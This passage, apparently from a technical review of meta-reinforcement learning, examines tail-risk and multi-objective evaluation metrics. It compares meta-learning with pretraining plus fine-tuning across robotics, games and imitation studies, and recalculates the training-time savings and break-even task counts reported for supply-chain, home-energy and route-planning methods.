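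Researchers can check for this problem more directly by also testing two agents, one that cannot adapt and one that receives the true task as an input. If the two score about the same, an agent has little to gain from adapting on that test.

### The hardest tasks

An average over test tasks can hide failures. If one agent scores 100 on 18 tasks and 0 on the other two, its average is 90, which is higher than that of an agent scoring 85 on all 20. But a haulage firm would probably prefer the second agent if the two tasks the first one failed involved driving on icy roads.

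Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, use the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, a measure that banks also use. It is the average score over the worst share α of the tasks:

CVaR_α = E[ V | V ≤ q_α ]

V is the agent's average return on a task, and q_α is the return below which a share α of the tasks fall. In the example with 20 tasks, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0 for the first agent and 85 for the second. At α = 1, the CVaR is the average return over all tasks, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the return on the single worst task.

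Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to reach a target beyond a chasm. A short route crosses a bridge that rain makes slippery, and the agent doesn't know how hard it is raining. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. RoML, their version of the algorithm, trains more often on the tasks with the lowest returns, and it learned to take a longer, safer route.

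They then compared the methods on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per method and 1,000 test tasks. RoML improved the CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of tasks, in all 18 comparisons with its parent algorithms. Some gains were substantial, such as from 1,072 to 1,259 for a cheetah of unknown mass. Others were negligible, such as from 1,140 to 1,141 with an uncertainty of about 30. The average over all tasks improved in only five of the 18 comparisons, so reporting only that average would have missed most of the benefit.

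Measuring the tail takes many test tasks, because the worst 5% of 20 tasks is a single task. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) leaves the worst case out of its reinforcement learning test because the results fluctuate too much, and reports the worst half of 80 navigation goals instead. Even on that half, the best method's lead over MAML, −28.4 against −29.2, was smaller than the uncertainty in MAML's score.

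A low score also doesn't always mean that the agent did badly, since some tasks allow only low returns. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the *sub-optimality gap*:

G_n(task) = best possible return − return after n steps of practice

One study had a simulated ant run at 36 target velocities arranged in a grid and recorded the largest gap between the agent's return and the best possible return after up to 6,000 steps. PEARL did well at low speeds and poorly at high ones, although its training had covered the whole range evenly. The drawback is that the best possible return must be estimated for every test task, which usually means training a specialist agent for each.

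Access to information also affects the comparison between Lin and colleagues' own method and MAML and PEARL. Their method beat both before any practice on the new task, but it was given the formula for the new reward, which MAML and PEARL cannot use.

### Scores for several objectives

When only the preferences change, an agent that takes them as input may need no practice, in which case there is no adaptation curve to measure. Researchers instead measure how good a range of outcomes the agent can produce. For example, its policies might achieve two outcomes, (3, 1) and (1, 3), where the first number is the return for speed and the second is the return for economy.

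The *hypervolume* is the size of the region between these outcomes and a *reference point* that is worse than all of them. With two objectives, it is an area. With the origin as the reference point, the outcome (3, 1) covers a rectangle of area 3, and so does (1, 3). The rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

The other common score is expected utility, which *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as

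EU = E_w [ max_v w · v ]

where v ranges over the available outcomes and w over the preference vectors. Take three users with the weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Their best weighted sums are 3, 2 and 3, so the expected utility is 8/3, or about 2.67.

Hypervolume depends on the reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes. Measured from the origin, the two outcomes above have a combined hypervolume of 5, while a single balanced outcome, (2.2, 2.2), has 4.84. Measured from (½, ½), the balanced outcome has the larger hypervolume, 2.89 compared with 2.25. Two papers with different reference points could therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) sets the point to the worst return found during training, which generally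 differs between experiments.

Expected utility needs no reference point, but it depends on the assumed distribution of user preferences. If all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected utility of the pair is 2.5 instead of 2.67. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) draws its preferences from a distribution that favours extreme weights, which would give 2.64 for two objectives.

The same paper also uses a different formula under the same name:

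EU = E_w [ w · J(π_w) ]

J(π_w) is the outcome the agent produces when a user asks for w, which may not be the best one available. The two formulas therefore give different results for the agent in the last section that always did the opposite of what its user asked. If its outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the first formula gives 8/3 and the second gives (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or 4/3. The hypervolume is 5 whether or not the agent follows its instructions. A reported expected utility is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the formula.

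Hypervolume and expected utility can also give different values to the same outcomes. In the last section's example, adding (4, 4) to (10, 0) and (0, 10) raises the hypervolume, measured from the origin, from 0 to 16. It adds nothing to the expected utility, because one of the other two outcomes always has a higher weighted sum. Conversely, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a water-management problem in which one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%.

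## Meta-learning compared with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning

A meta-learned agent has already trained on many tasks, so it should beat an agent that starts from random weights even if learning to adapt adds nothing. A fairer comparison is with an agent pretrained on the same tasks without meta-learning and then fine-tuned on the new one. From 2019 onwards, researchers in image recognition found that this simpler approach could match meta-learning methods. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, made the same comparison for reinforcement learning.

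### Coinrun, robot arms and Atari

Like the designers of Meta-World, Mandi and colleagues objected to tests whose "new" tasks are only variations of old ones, and they suspected that such tests had made meta-learning look better than it was. They chose three benchmarks in which the agent acts on images and the test tasks look different from the training tasks. They compared plain pretraining, in which one policy trains on all the tasks at once, with three meta-learning methods: Reptile, PEARL and RL². Reptile moves the starting weights towards those it reaches on individual tasks. PEARL learns from stored experience and RL² from fresh experience, so neither suited the base algorithms of all three benchmarks.

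| | Coinrun | RLBench | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 10 robot-arm tasks | Up to 10 games |
| Testing | 20 new levels | 1 left-out task, in five splits | 5 new games |
| Practice on each test task | 2 million steps | About 9 hours | 100,000 steps |
| Meta-learning methods | Reptile, RL² | Reptile, PEARL | Reptile, PEARL |
| Plain pretraining with fine-tuning | Best | Level with Reptile, ahead of PEARL | No clear lead over training from scratch |

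In Coinrun, the platform game on which agents needed 81 million steps to match a person, every level has its own layout and colours. Each agent pretrained for 100 million steps, which took ten hours on one graphics processor for the agent with ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning that agent on a new level then took about ten minutes. It learned faster than the other agents and ended with a higher score, whether it had pretrained on 100 levels or 10,000. Fine-tuning also worked better after pretraining on more levels.

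Reptile also improved on the new levels. After pretraining on 10,000 levels, it earned an average reward of 5.3 on those levels, compared with 7.5 for the plain agent, so part of its deficit may come from learning less in the same 100 million steps. RL² did not improve on the new levels, even though it earned 7.8 on the training levels, slightly more than the plain agent.

RLBench is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with a camera, such as lifting the lid off a saucepan or turning on a lamp. The rewards are sparse, so the researchers gave the agents five demonstrations of each training task. On tasks left out of training, with no demonstrations, plain fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped the agent that started from scratch, but the fine-tuned agents did almost as well without them.

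Before any practice on the new tasks, the pretrained arm pushed a button in 63% of attempts and picked up a cup in 36%, but it almost never managed the other three tasks. Its network has a coarse stage, which chooses where to look, and a fine stage, which works out the precise movement. Fine-tuning only the fine stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both, so the arm had probably learned in general which objects were worth handling. Fine-tuning on the new task alone worked better than mixing in the old tasks. Forgetting did not matter here because the arm no longer needed its old skills, unlike the NetHack agent in an earlier section.

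On Atari, pretraining helped in some games and hurt in others. Reptile pretrained on ten games clearly outperformed training from scratch on Assault, but did worse on Ms Pacman and Beam Rider. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the games share too little for skills to carry over, and found that keeping only the image-processing layers made little difference. But the agents pretrained for just 1 million steps, or 100,000 per game if divided evenly among the ten games. That is no more than the test allowed for learning a new game from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about what longer pretraining would achieve.

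### Why inferring the task did not help

Mandi and colleagues explain the results by an assumption that they built into the tests. No two tasks share any combination of state and action:

(S_i × A_i) ∩ (S_j × A_j) = ∅ for any two different tasks i and j

An agent can therefore tell from a single image whether it is playing Pong or Breakout. PEARL adapts by inferring a description of the task from its experience, but here the image already contains that information. Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL never learned to produce a useful description because it could earn its training rewards without one.

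Two side experiments support this explanation. In one, the arm had to push buttons of different colours, which are far more alike than separate RLBench tasks. PEARL adapted, but this is weak evidence because all the methods could handle new colours without practice. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three new Atari games. It did about as well as the other pretrained agents, so its starting weights were good enough and the problem was its way of adapting.

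When the task is obvious, the agent still lacks the skill to do it. An image of a lamp shows a robot arm which object to operate, but not how to work the switch. Fine-tuning can teach the arm this skill by updating its weights, whereas PEARL keeps the weights frozen when adapting to a new task.

The same assumption, that observations reveal the task, also makes plain pretraining easier. Suppose a cheetah has to run forwards in half the training tasks and backwards in the other half, and nothing it observes reveals which. A policy without memory that runs forwards at speed v earns v in half the tasks and −v in the rest, so its average reward is zero and pretraining gives it no incentive to run. If an arrow on the ground showed the direction, pretraining would work well because a single policy could learn both tasks. Mandi and colleagues removed this kind of ambiguity, and with it the main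 reason to use a memory and the main disadvantage of a policy without one.

### How far this result reaches

The agents practiced on new tasks much longer than most meta-learning methods are designed for. In Coinrun, PPO collected 65,536 steps per round and made 96 gradient updates from them, so 2 million steps allowed about 30 rounds and 2,900 updates. MAML's standard tests use one to three updates. A robot taking ten actions a second would need more than two days of continuous movement to collect 2 million steps. Fine-tuning was also ahead earlier in the Coinrun runs, so the long practice doesn't explain the whole result, but the experiment can't show which method is best after a handful of episodes.

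The meta-learning methods are also old, dating from 2016 to 2019. The comparison included no later agents that read long histories or train a memory while they act. It used Reptile instead of full MAML because Reptile is simpler and works with any of the base algorithms.

Mandi and colleagues name the small number of pretraining tasks in RLBench and Atari as a limitation. For Coinrun and RLBench, they report five runs in the main text but three in the appendix. Neither problem obviously favours meta-learning or fine-tuning, but small differences between methods mean little with so few runs.

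The design also excluded tasks with hidden goals, which is a much larger omission. When Najar and colleagues hid the goal in a pushing task, METTA did much worse with its memory updates switched off. Mandi and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to tasks that an agent can recognise at once but can't yet do. They did note earlier research on simple robots in which training on many variations of a task and then fine-tuning came close to meta-learning, so ambiguity about the task doesn't by itself guarantee that meta-learning will do better.

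### The same methods on variations and on new kinds of task

One study compared both approaches on both kinds of test. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, proposed MACAW, which applies MAML's idea to recorded data. Because the agent can't collect new experience while it pretrains, MACAW avoids bootstrapping, which tends to go wrong when an agent overestimates actions missing from the data. Instead it imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well:

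loss = −log π(a | s) · exp((G − V(s)) / c)

G is the return that followed the recorded action, V(s) is the return expected from that state, and c sets how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. With c = 1, an action followed by a return 1 higher than expected gets a weight of 2.7, and one followed by a return 1 lower gets 0.37.

A single gradient step on this loss can lose information about the task. If the policy proposes an action of 0, a recorded action of 1 with weight 1 produces the same gradient as a recorded action of 0.1 with weight 10. MACAW therefore also trains the network to predict how much better than expected each action was, so that the two cases produce different gradients.

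The comparison agent pretrained on the same recordings with the same kind of weighted imitation, then fine-tuned for 20 gradient steps on each new task. On simulated robots with changing directions, speeds or physical properties, MACAW did better throughout. The pretrained agent made progress on the two cheetah problems, but it couldn't adapt well on a walker with unknown physical properties or an ant with an unknown direction. MACAW also did better with few training tasks. With only three target speeds to train on, it still found a reasonable solution, while plain pretraining gave no useful starting point.

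On Meta-World's ML45, which tests unfamiliar kinds of task, the order reversed. MACAW reached a high success rate early, then began to overfit. Even with training stopped at the best moment, it would have performed slightly worse than plain pretraining. This contrast is informative because the research group, the data and the basic learning rule stayed the same while the kind of task changed. However, Meta-World's rewards at the time ranged over five orders of magnitude, and Mitchell and colleagues suspect that this affected the results. MACAW's extra parts might be more sensitive to badly scaled rewards than simple imitation is, so the reversal may not be due to the tasks alone.

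Practice in the environment raised MACAW's return on two tasks and lowered it on a third. On the cheetah with a hidden target speed, the return rose from −121.6 after adapting to 256 recorded steps to −64.0 after 10,000 steps of practice. The ant's return rose from 251.9 to 370.2, but the walker's fell from 324.9 to 286.0, so meta-learning a starting point doesn't guarantee that further fine-tuning will help.

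### Learning from demonstrations

Neither comparison shows how much of a meta-learner's advantage comes from learning to adapt and how much from practising on varied tasks. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (Patacchiola, Sun and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate the two. Its experiments used 154 variants of three simulated robots, which differed in limb mass, limb length, joint movement or ground friction. An agent had to imitate a policy already trained for one variant, using 1, 10, 25 or 50 recorded episodes (shots) and no rewards.

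Three of their agents matter most here:

- **Single-environment fine-tuning.** The agent learned to control the standard robot by ordinary reinforcement learning.
- **Meta-learning.** The agent trained with first-order MAML on recordings from many variants.
- **Multi-task pretraining.** The agent learned to imitate the same recordings as the meta-learner, with no special training for adaptation.

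All three then made the same number of passes through the new recordings. The last two had practised on three of the four kinds of change and had not seen the fourth before. The table gives the average squared error between the agent's actions and those of the policy it imitated, so lower is better.

| Robot | Fine-tuning, 1 shot | Meta-learning, 1 shot | Fine-tuning, 10 shots | Meta-learning, 10 shots |
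|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

(The meta-learner's figure of 0.01 on the half-cheetah is probably a misprint for 0.10, since it would otherwise have done worse with ten recordings than with one.)

Meta-learning clearly led with one recording, but its lead had nearly vanished by ten, and the two methods were equal to within the fourth decimal place at 25 and 50. Multi-task pretraining, however, matched or slightly beat meta-learning with one recording and was the best method with 25 or more. Meta-learning's lead with one recording therefore seems to have come from its varied training data, which the multi-task agent also had, with little or no contribution from the objective of adapting quickly.

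The errors measure how closely an agent copies a policy, not how well it performs. If the policy walks badly, a perfect copy will too. The changes affected only the robots' bodies and the ground, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare when the goal changes.

### Fine-tuning large transformer agents

Newer agents are often transformers pretrained on recordings from many tasks. In *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-based Agents*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how best to fine-tune them. Their agent receives a short excerpt from a demonstration of the task as part of its input, so it can identify the task before any fine-tuning. On Meta-World, they pretrained it on 45 kinds of task and adapted it to five others. For each environment, they fine-tuned it on 50 recorded episodes, between 0.1% and 1.1% of the amount used in pretraining.

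Plain supervised fine-tuning makes the agent copy the recorded actions. Hu and colleagues added a term that rewards actions with a high estimated value:

loss = (a − π(s))² − α · Q(s, π(s))

The first part keeps the agent near the recorded actions, and the second lets it depart from them when the value network, Q, gives another action a higher value. The table gives the average returns when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

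| Environment | Before fine-tuning | Copying only | Copying plus value term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, new directions | 259.6 | 401.6 | 412.2 |
| Half-cheetah, direction | 600.5 | 634.6 | 642.6 |
| Half-cheetah, new speeds | −138.0 | −133.0 | −119.8 |
| Meta-World, new kinds of task | 414.2 | 441.1 | 553.4 |

On Meta-World, the value term raised the gain from 6% to 34%, though the uncertainty on the 34% is about 35 points. The choice of which parameters to change also mattered. Adjusting only the demonstration excerpt left the Meta-World score unchanged with every algorithm, probably because the excerpt had too few parameters to teach the agent a new skill. Some pure reinforcement learning methods did best when they changed only a small added module, because noisy updates to the whole network made it unstable.

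Hu and colleagues chose the best version of the agent from each training run, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. They compared fine-tuning methods only with one another, not with a meta-learning method or an agent trained from scratch. Their results show that fine-tuning is now a stronger baseline than the plain version used in earlier comparisons, but they do not show that it would beat a modern meta-learner.

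Fine-tuning a large agent can also take a lot of computing time. On a single graphics processor, fine-tuning took about two and a half hours for the smallest agent and about 11 hours for a version with 194 million weights. Fine-tuning a 334-million-weight robot agent took three days on eight processors. The value term improved the robot agent's success rate on three of four sets of tasks, including the longest ones (from 63.8% to 67.8%), and lowered it slightly on the fourth.

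In all of these studies of recorded data, the recordings for a new task came from agents that had already trained on that task. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, trained a separate agent on each task for between 1 million and 5 million steps to produce them. This training is unnecessary if a person can demonstrate the task or a company has logs from an earlier system. Otherwise, someone must first train another agent on the new task to produce even the few recordings needed.

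### Recent comparisons

The newest direct comparisons use language models as agents, and they favour meta-learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, which trains a model over several attempts at the same task and lets it reflect on its mistakes between attempts. The model's weights don't change on a new task. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, LaMer improved performance by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. It also did better on harder tasks and on tasks it had not trained for.

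*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to games against other players. Its agent outperformed existing methods and adapted to opponents it had not met. An opponent's strategy is an example of a hidden task because the agent can learn it only by playing.

The gains in both studies are over agents trained by other methods, not over ordinary agents fine-tuned on each new game. These gains support the view that ordinary training produces agents that explore poorly, but it remains open whether a few hours of fine-tuning would close the gap.

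The lack of a comparison with ordinary pretraining is a more serious problem for robot arms. Neither Atamuradov's test of MAML nor the tests of METTA by Najar and colleagues included an ordinary agent pretrained on the same tasks. With the same 12,500 fine-tuning steps, such an agent might do nearly as well as METTA or much worse.

Mandi and colleagues recommend that future research on meta-learning include multi-task pretraining with fine-tuning as a standard baseline. This is a sound recommendation because such an agent is simpler to train than a meta-learner and usually takes less compute. Comparing the two also separates the benefit of learning to adapt from the benefit of varied experience. For a fair test, both agents need the same training tasks, the same amount of data and the same practice on the new task, and researchers should report scores at several points during adaptation.

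### When each approach tends to win

Plain pretraining with fine-tuning is the better first choice when the agent can tell what the new task is but lacks the skill to do it. RLBench and ML45 are examples, as is a truck fitted with a crane the driver has never used. Fine-tuning is also the safer choice when the agent can easily take hundreds of thousands of practice steps, or when someone can supply a few dozen good demonstrations. It can still fail, as it did in a home-energy study described in the next section.

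Meta-learning is more likely to outperform ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning when the agent has the skills it needs but must quickly find out which ones the situation requires. Examples include a hidden target speed, an unknown opponent and an icy road. Memory-based methods suit these cases best because they can adapt within an episode. An ordinary pretrained policy that has averaged over conflicting tasks starts from a poor position if it must adapt from rewards in only a few episodes. For meta-learning to help, the changes must also resemble those in meta-training, or the agent will have learned to look for the wrong thing.

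When a change is hidden and unfamiliar, an agent may need to infer the task and also update its parameters. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes combining the two. The agent first infers the task from a small set of recordings and a written description. It then takes a few gradient steps, and the number of parameters they change is at most 1% of the number in the main network. Inferring the task lets the agent choose which of its existing skills to start from, and the gradient steps can correct what those skills still get wrong.

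## Reported savings in training time, recalculated

Papers on meta-learning tend to emphasize how little training an agent needs to adapt to each new task. The overall saving in training time also depends on how long meta-training takes and how many new tasks that time is spread over.

### The break-even number

Let C_meta be the cost of meta-training, C_adapt the cost of adapting the meta-trained agent to one new task, and C_scratch the cost of training a new agent for that task from scratch. After n new tasks, the first approach has cost C_meta + n·C_adapt and the second n·C_scratch. The two totals are equal at the *break-even number*:

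N = C_meta / (C_scratch − C_adapt)

Mandi and colleagues pretrained their Coinrun agents for 100 million steps and adapted them for 2 million. If training from scratch takes 5 million steps, adaptation saves 3 million per task, and the savings make up for the pretraining at the 34th task. A firm whose task changes once a month would wait almost three years. If training from scratch takes 25 million steps, the fifth task is enough, and the firm would wait five months. If it takes only 2.5 million, the firm would need 200 tasks.

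The formula is valid only when both agents end up equally good, so C_scratch should count only the training needed to reach the adapted agent's score. For example, if an agent trained from scratch runs for 25 million steps but passes the adapted agent's score after 5 million, the correct N is 34, whereas using all 25 million steps would give 5. If the adapted agent can never match one trained from scratch, as OpenAI Five could not match Rerun, the formula doesn't apply.

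The three costs also need a common unit, because some steps cost more than others. If meta-training runs in a simulator and a simulated step costs a thousandth as much as a step on a real robot, the 100 million simulated steps cost as much as 100,000 real ones. Saving 3 million real steps on the first task would then more than cover that cost.

The result also depends on which alternative meta-learning is compared with. In an invented example, ordinary pretraining takes 50 million steps and fine-tuning 3 million per task, while meta-training takes 100 million and adaptation 2 million per task. Compared with pretraining, meta-learning takes 50 million extra steps at the start and saves 1 million per task, so it needs 50 tasks to recover the difference. Compared with training from scratch at 25 million steps per task, it uses fewer total steps from the fifth task onward.

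Beikmohammadi and colleagues report enough to calculate N for their navigation task, and they state that the method reduces total training only if enough agents adapt. Their abstract gives an order-of-magnitude saving for a new agent. Meta-training took 90,000 episodes and saved each new agent about 2,000 episodes of training from scratch, so N is about 45 agents, but they tested the method on three.

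The savings in training time depend on the success rate a user needs. The starting policy reached the goal in 75% of episodes, and one good gradient step raised this to as much as 86%. An agent trained for a single goal with a large budget reached about 90%. A user who needed 90% would have to keep training the adapted agent, and the experiment did not measure how much more training that would take.

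### Supply chains

MIRACL, the supply-chain method of Rachman and colleagues, is one of the few recent methods with published times for both phases. Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Generate a random supply chain.
2. Turn it into ten problems by applying ten preference vectors.
3. Adapt a copy of the policy to each problem, as in MAML, and update the starting weights from all ten.
4. Shift the preference vectors towards outcomes that the agent has not yet produced.

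In the last step, the algorithm compares each new outcome with its nearest neighbour in an archive of the best outcomes so far. It multiplies by 1.05 the weight of every objective on which the new outcome is at least as good, and divides the other weights by 1.05. Suppose the weights for profit, emissions and service are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the new outcome is better than its neighbour on profit but worse on the other two objectives. After rescaling, the weights become about (0.42, 0.29, 0.29), which pushes the policy further towards profit and away from this neighbour.

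For each new supply chain, Rachman and colleagues then fine-tuned 21 policies, one per preference vector, to give the user a range of compromises. They compared this method with MORL/D, which trains a population of policies from scratch with a version of SAC, and with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly recombines its best solutions and uses no reinforcement learning. The supply chains had 7, 13 or 24 sites. The table gives the published times in minutes and the savings they imply.

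| | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training, once | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning, per task | 14 | 47 | 77 |
| MORL/D from scratch | 84 | 95 | 111 |
| NSGA-II | 2 | 10 | 47 |
| Saving over MORL/D | 83% | 51% | 31% |
| Saving if one task bears all the meta-training | 74% | 38% | 18% |

At every problem size, meta-training saves at least as much wall-clock time on the first task as it takes to run. But the saving shrinks as the problem grows, and firms most need it on large problems.

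NSGA-II was faster than fine-tuning MIRACL at every size, but MIRACL found better solutions, with a significantly higher hypervolume in all three cases. A firm that needs a reasonable plan for a small network in two minutes gains nothing from meta-learning.

On complex tasks, the comparison with MORL/D has the opposite problem, because MIRACL's hypervolume was about 20% lower. Rachman and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected with ten runs per method. If the difference is real, MORL/D passed MIRACL's level before its 111 minutes were up, and the saving at equal quality is less than 31%. If MORL/D did so within MIRACL's 77 minutes, there is no saving. Rachman and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning could narrow the gap, but 34 more minutes would eliminate the time saving.

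The published advantage in hypervolume was about 10% on the simple tasks and 6% on the moderate tasks. Only the advantage on the simple tasks was a significant lead over MORL/D. Equal or better quality is therefore a fair assumption for simple tasks and a plausible one for moderate tasks.

### Why the steps fell more than the minutes

Rachman and colleagues report that fine-tuning took 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps for the three sizes, compared with about 500,000 for training from scratch. Taken at face value, this is a saving of 96% to 99% in steps, far more than the saving in minutes.

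The smaller numbers almost certainly apply to each of the 21 policies. The published pseudocode runs the stated number of steps once per policy. PPO, the algorithm used in fine-tuning, was also set to collect 2,048 steps before each update. If 21 policies shared 5,000 steps, each would get 238, too few for one update. The speeds also support this reading. MORL/D ran about 100 steps per second on the simple task. Fine-tuning would have run at 125 steps per second if 5,000 were the figure per policy, but at 6 if it were the total.

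The totals are then 105,000, 315,000 and 420,000 steps, and the savings over 500,000 are 79%, 37% and 16%. These are close to the savings in minutes and shrink in the same way. (A table of settings in the appendix lists 500,000 total steps for fine-tuning as well. If that were the true total, there would be no saving in steps.)

Meta-training took 1 million steps, so the break-even number is much higher when calculated in steps than in minutes. Four parallel workers collected data during meta-training, and Rachman and colleagues mention parallel workers only for that phase. If the other phases used one worker each, counting worker-minutes instead of elapsed minutes would quadruple the time for meta-training but not for the other phases.

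| Break-even number, in tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker-minutes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Environment steps | 3 | 6 | 13 |

On complex tasks, a firm that pays for machine time would lose money on the first task and come out ahead on the second. The larger change comes from counting steps instead of minutes, because meta-training ran at about 2,100 steps per second on the simple task, 17 times as fast as fine-tuning. Using four workers can explain at most a fourfold difference. Something else, perhaps the software, must explain the rest, and a firm with a different set-up might not get the same speed.

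Meta-learning also may not account for the whole saving. MIRACL's fine-tuning uses PPO and MORL/D uses SAC, so the algorithm changed along with the starting weights. An ordinary agent pretrained on the same random supply chains would have been a useful third comparison.

The new tasks resembled the old ones. The simulator varied average demand by up to 10% around set values, and costs and prices over a similar range, so MIRACL prepares for changes such as a supplier raising its prices by 5%. Each size of supply network needed its own meta-training, because the number of observations and actions grows with the number of sites. Adding a warehouse would therefore require another round of meta-training.

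### Home energy

A very large percentage saving can come from something other than meta-learning, as an older study shows. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Sustainable Home Energy Management*, trained an agent to control a water heater in a simulated London house with solar panels. The heater must run for four hours between midnight and 8 a.m. every day. The agent decides each hour whether to switch it on, weighing the electricity bill against comfort, defined as running the heater in the assigned period.

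Solar power changes with the weather, so Lu and colleagues looked for days on which conditions had shifted. They used an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. When the autoencoder reproduced new data worse than its recent daily average, they counted the day as a new context and trained the autoencoder further. This method identified 12 days in the year. They then meta-trained the agent on those days with Reptile and fine-tuned it briefly at each shift.

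The best meta-trained agent used 96.71% less training data and 61.1% fewer training steps than an agent trained on the whole year. Both percentages are arithmetically correct. The meta-trained agent used twelve days of data, or 288 hourly samples, while a year contains 8,760. It used 14,400 steps for meta-training and 1,152 (12 × 96) for fine-tuning, a total of 15,552, compared with 40,000 for the full-year agent.

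The table's two expected utility columns compare the same base algorithm without and with a learned model of the environment.

| Training | Hours of data | Steps | Expected utility, no model | Expected utility, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January only | 720 | 40,000 | 148.9 | 156.4 |
| January, then fine-tuning at each shift | 1,008 | 100,000 | 150.3 | 147.1 |
| Whole year | 8,760 | 40,000 | 203.4 | 189.7 |
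| The 12 days together, no meta-learning | 288 | 40,000 | 178.4 | 197.3 |
| The 12 days, Reptile | 288 | 14,400 | 199.8 | 188.2 |
| The 12 days, Reptile, then fine-tuning | 288 | 15,552 | 215.4 | 199.2 |

The agent in the fourth row used the same 288 samples without meta-learning. With a learned model it did better than the agent trained on the whole year, and without one it did 12% worse. The data saving therefore comes from choosing 12 varied days. Twelve days picked at random might have worked too, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

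Reptile's own contribution, the difference between the fourth row and the last, is 21% without a learned model and 1% with one. The second row is the home-energy failure from the previous section, where 60,000 extra steps of plain fine-tuning barely changed one version of the agent and made the other worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to features that had become too fixed during training on January's weather.

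The saving in steps is less certain than it looks, because Lu and colleagues gave every agent trained without Reptile a fixed initial budget of 40,000 steps. An agent trained on only the 12 days went over each hour about 139 times. It may have reached its final score long before the end, or even peaked and then got worse. Calculating C_scratch for the break-even formula would require the step at which each comparison agent first matched the meta-trained one.

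More seriously, no context in the test was new. Lu and colleagues found the 12 shifts by running the autoencoder over a full year of data and then tested the agents on the same year. The meta-trained agent had already practised on the days it later adapted to. The agent trained on the whole year had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither result shows how the agents would perform in the following year. The figure of 288 also counts only the data the policy trained on, while the autoencoder had to read all 8,760 hours.

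One of the published scores also looks too high. The simulator gives one point of comfort for each required hour, or four a day, so a year can earn at most 1,460. The agents trained on the whole year scored 1,460. The fine-tuned meta-learner scored 1,500, which would take 375 days. If its total did cover 375 days, scaling its results to 365 would cut its lead in expected utility over the year-trained agent from 5.9% to about 3%.

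### Route planning

The amount of meta-training needed for delivery routes can be calculated from published settings. In *Meta-Learning-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to solve a travelling salesman problem with two kinds of distance. The network receives a list of cities and produces a route that visits each of them once. Because a user who cares about both distances wants a range of compromises, they produced 100 policies, one for each of 100 evenly spaced preference vectors.

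They compared Reptile with a transfer method that trains the first policy for 5,000 updates and then passes its weights along the line, fine-tuning each neighbour in turn. These are the results for 50 cities:

| Method | Updates per policy | Total updates for 100 policies | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 10 | 1,000 | 496.8 |
| Reptile | 100 | 10,000 | 504.7 |
| Transfer | 100 | 14,900 | 484.5 |
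| Transfer | 1,000 | 104,000 | 500.3 |

Reptile performed better with 100 updates per policy than the transfer method did with 1,000, and its fine-tuning needed about a tenth as many updates in total. But meta-training took another 2.5 million updates (5,000 rounds, each with five preference vectors and 100 updates per vector). At the published speed of 1.1 seconds per update, that is about 32 days of computing if the updates run one after another. The transfer method takes 32 hours to produce its 100 policies, and Reptile's fine-tuning takes about 3 hours.

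Each set of 100 policies saves 94,000 updates, so it takes 27 sets to make up for the updates used in meta-training. The true break-even number may be lower, because the transfer method would need more than 1,000 updates per policy to match Reptile's hypervolume. The number may also matter little, because a trained set of policies works on new cities without further training. A firm with 100 policies already has one for nearly every preference, and few firms would need 27 sets.

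The case for meta-learning is stronger when one round of meta-training can serve more than one problem size. Zhang and colleagues took starting weights meta-trained on 50-city problems and fine-tuned them for 100 cities. With 100 updates per policy, they did slightly better than the transfer method trained directly on 100 cities with 1,000 updates per policy.

In 2023, Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced both costs in *Efficient Meta Neural Heuristic for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*. Their method meta-trains one network on several preference vectors at once, and the vectors share every layer except the last. This cuts meta-training time to roughly half for two objectives and a third for three.

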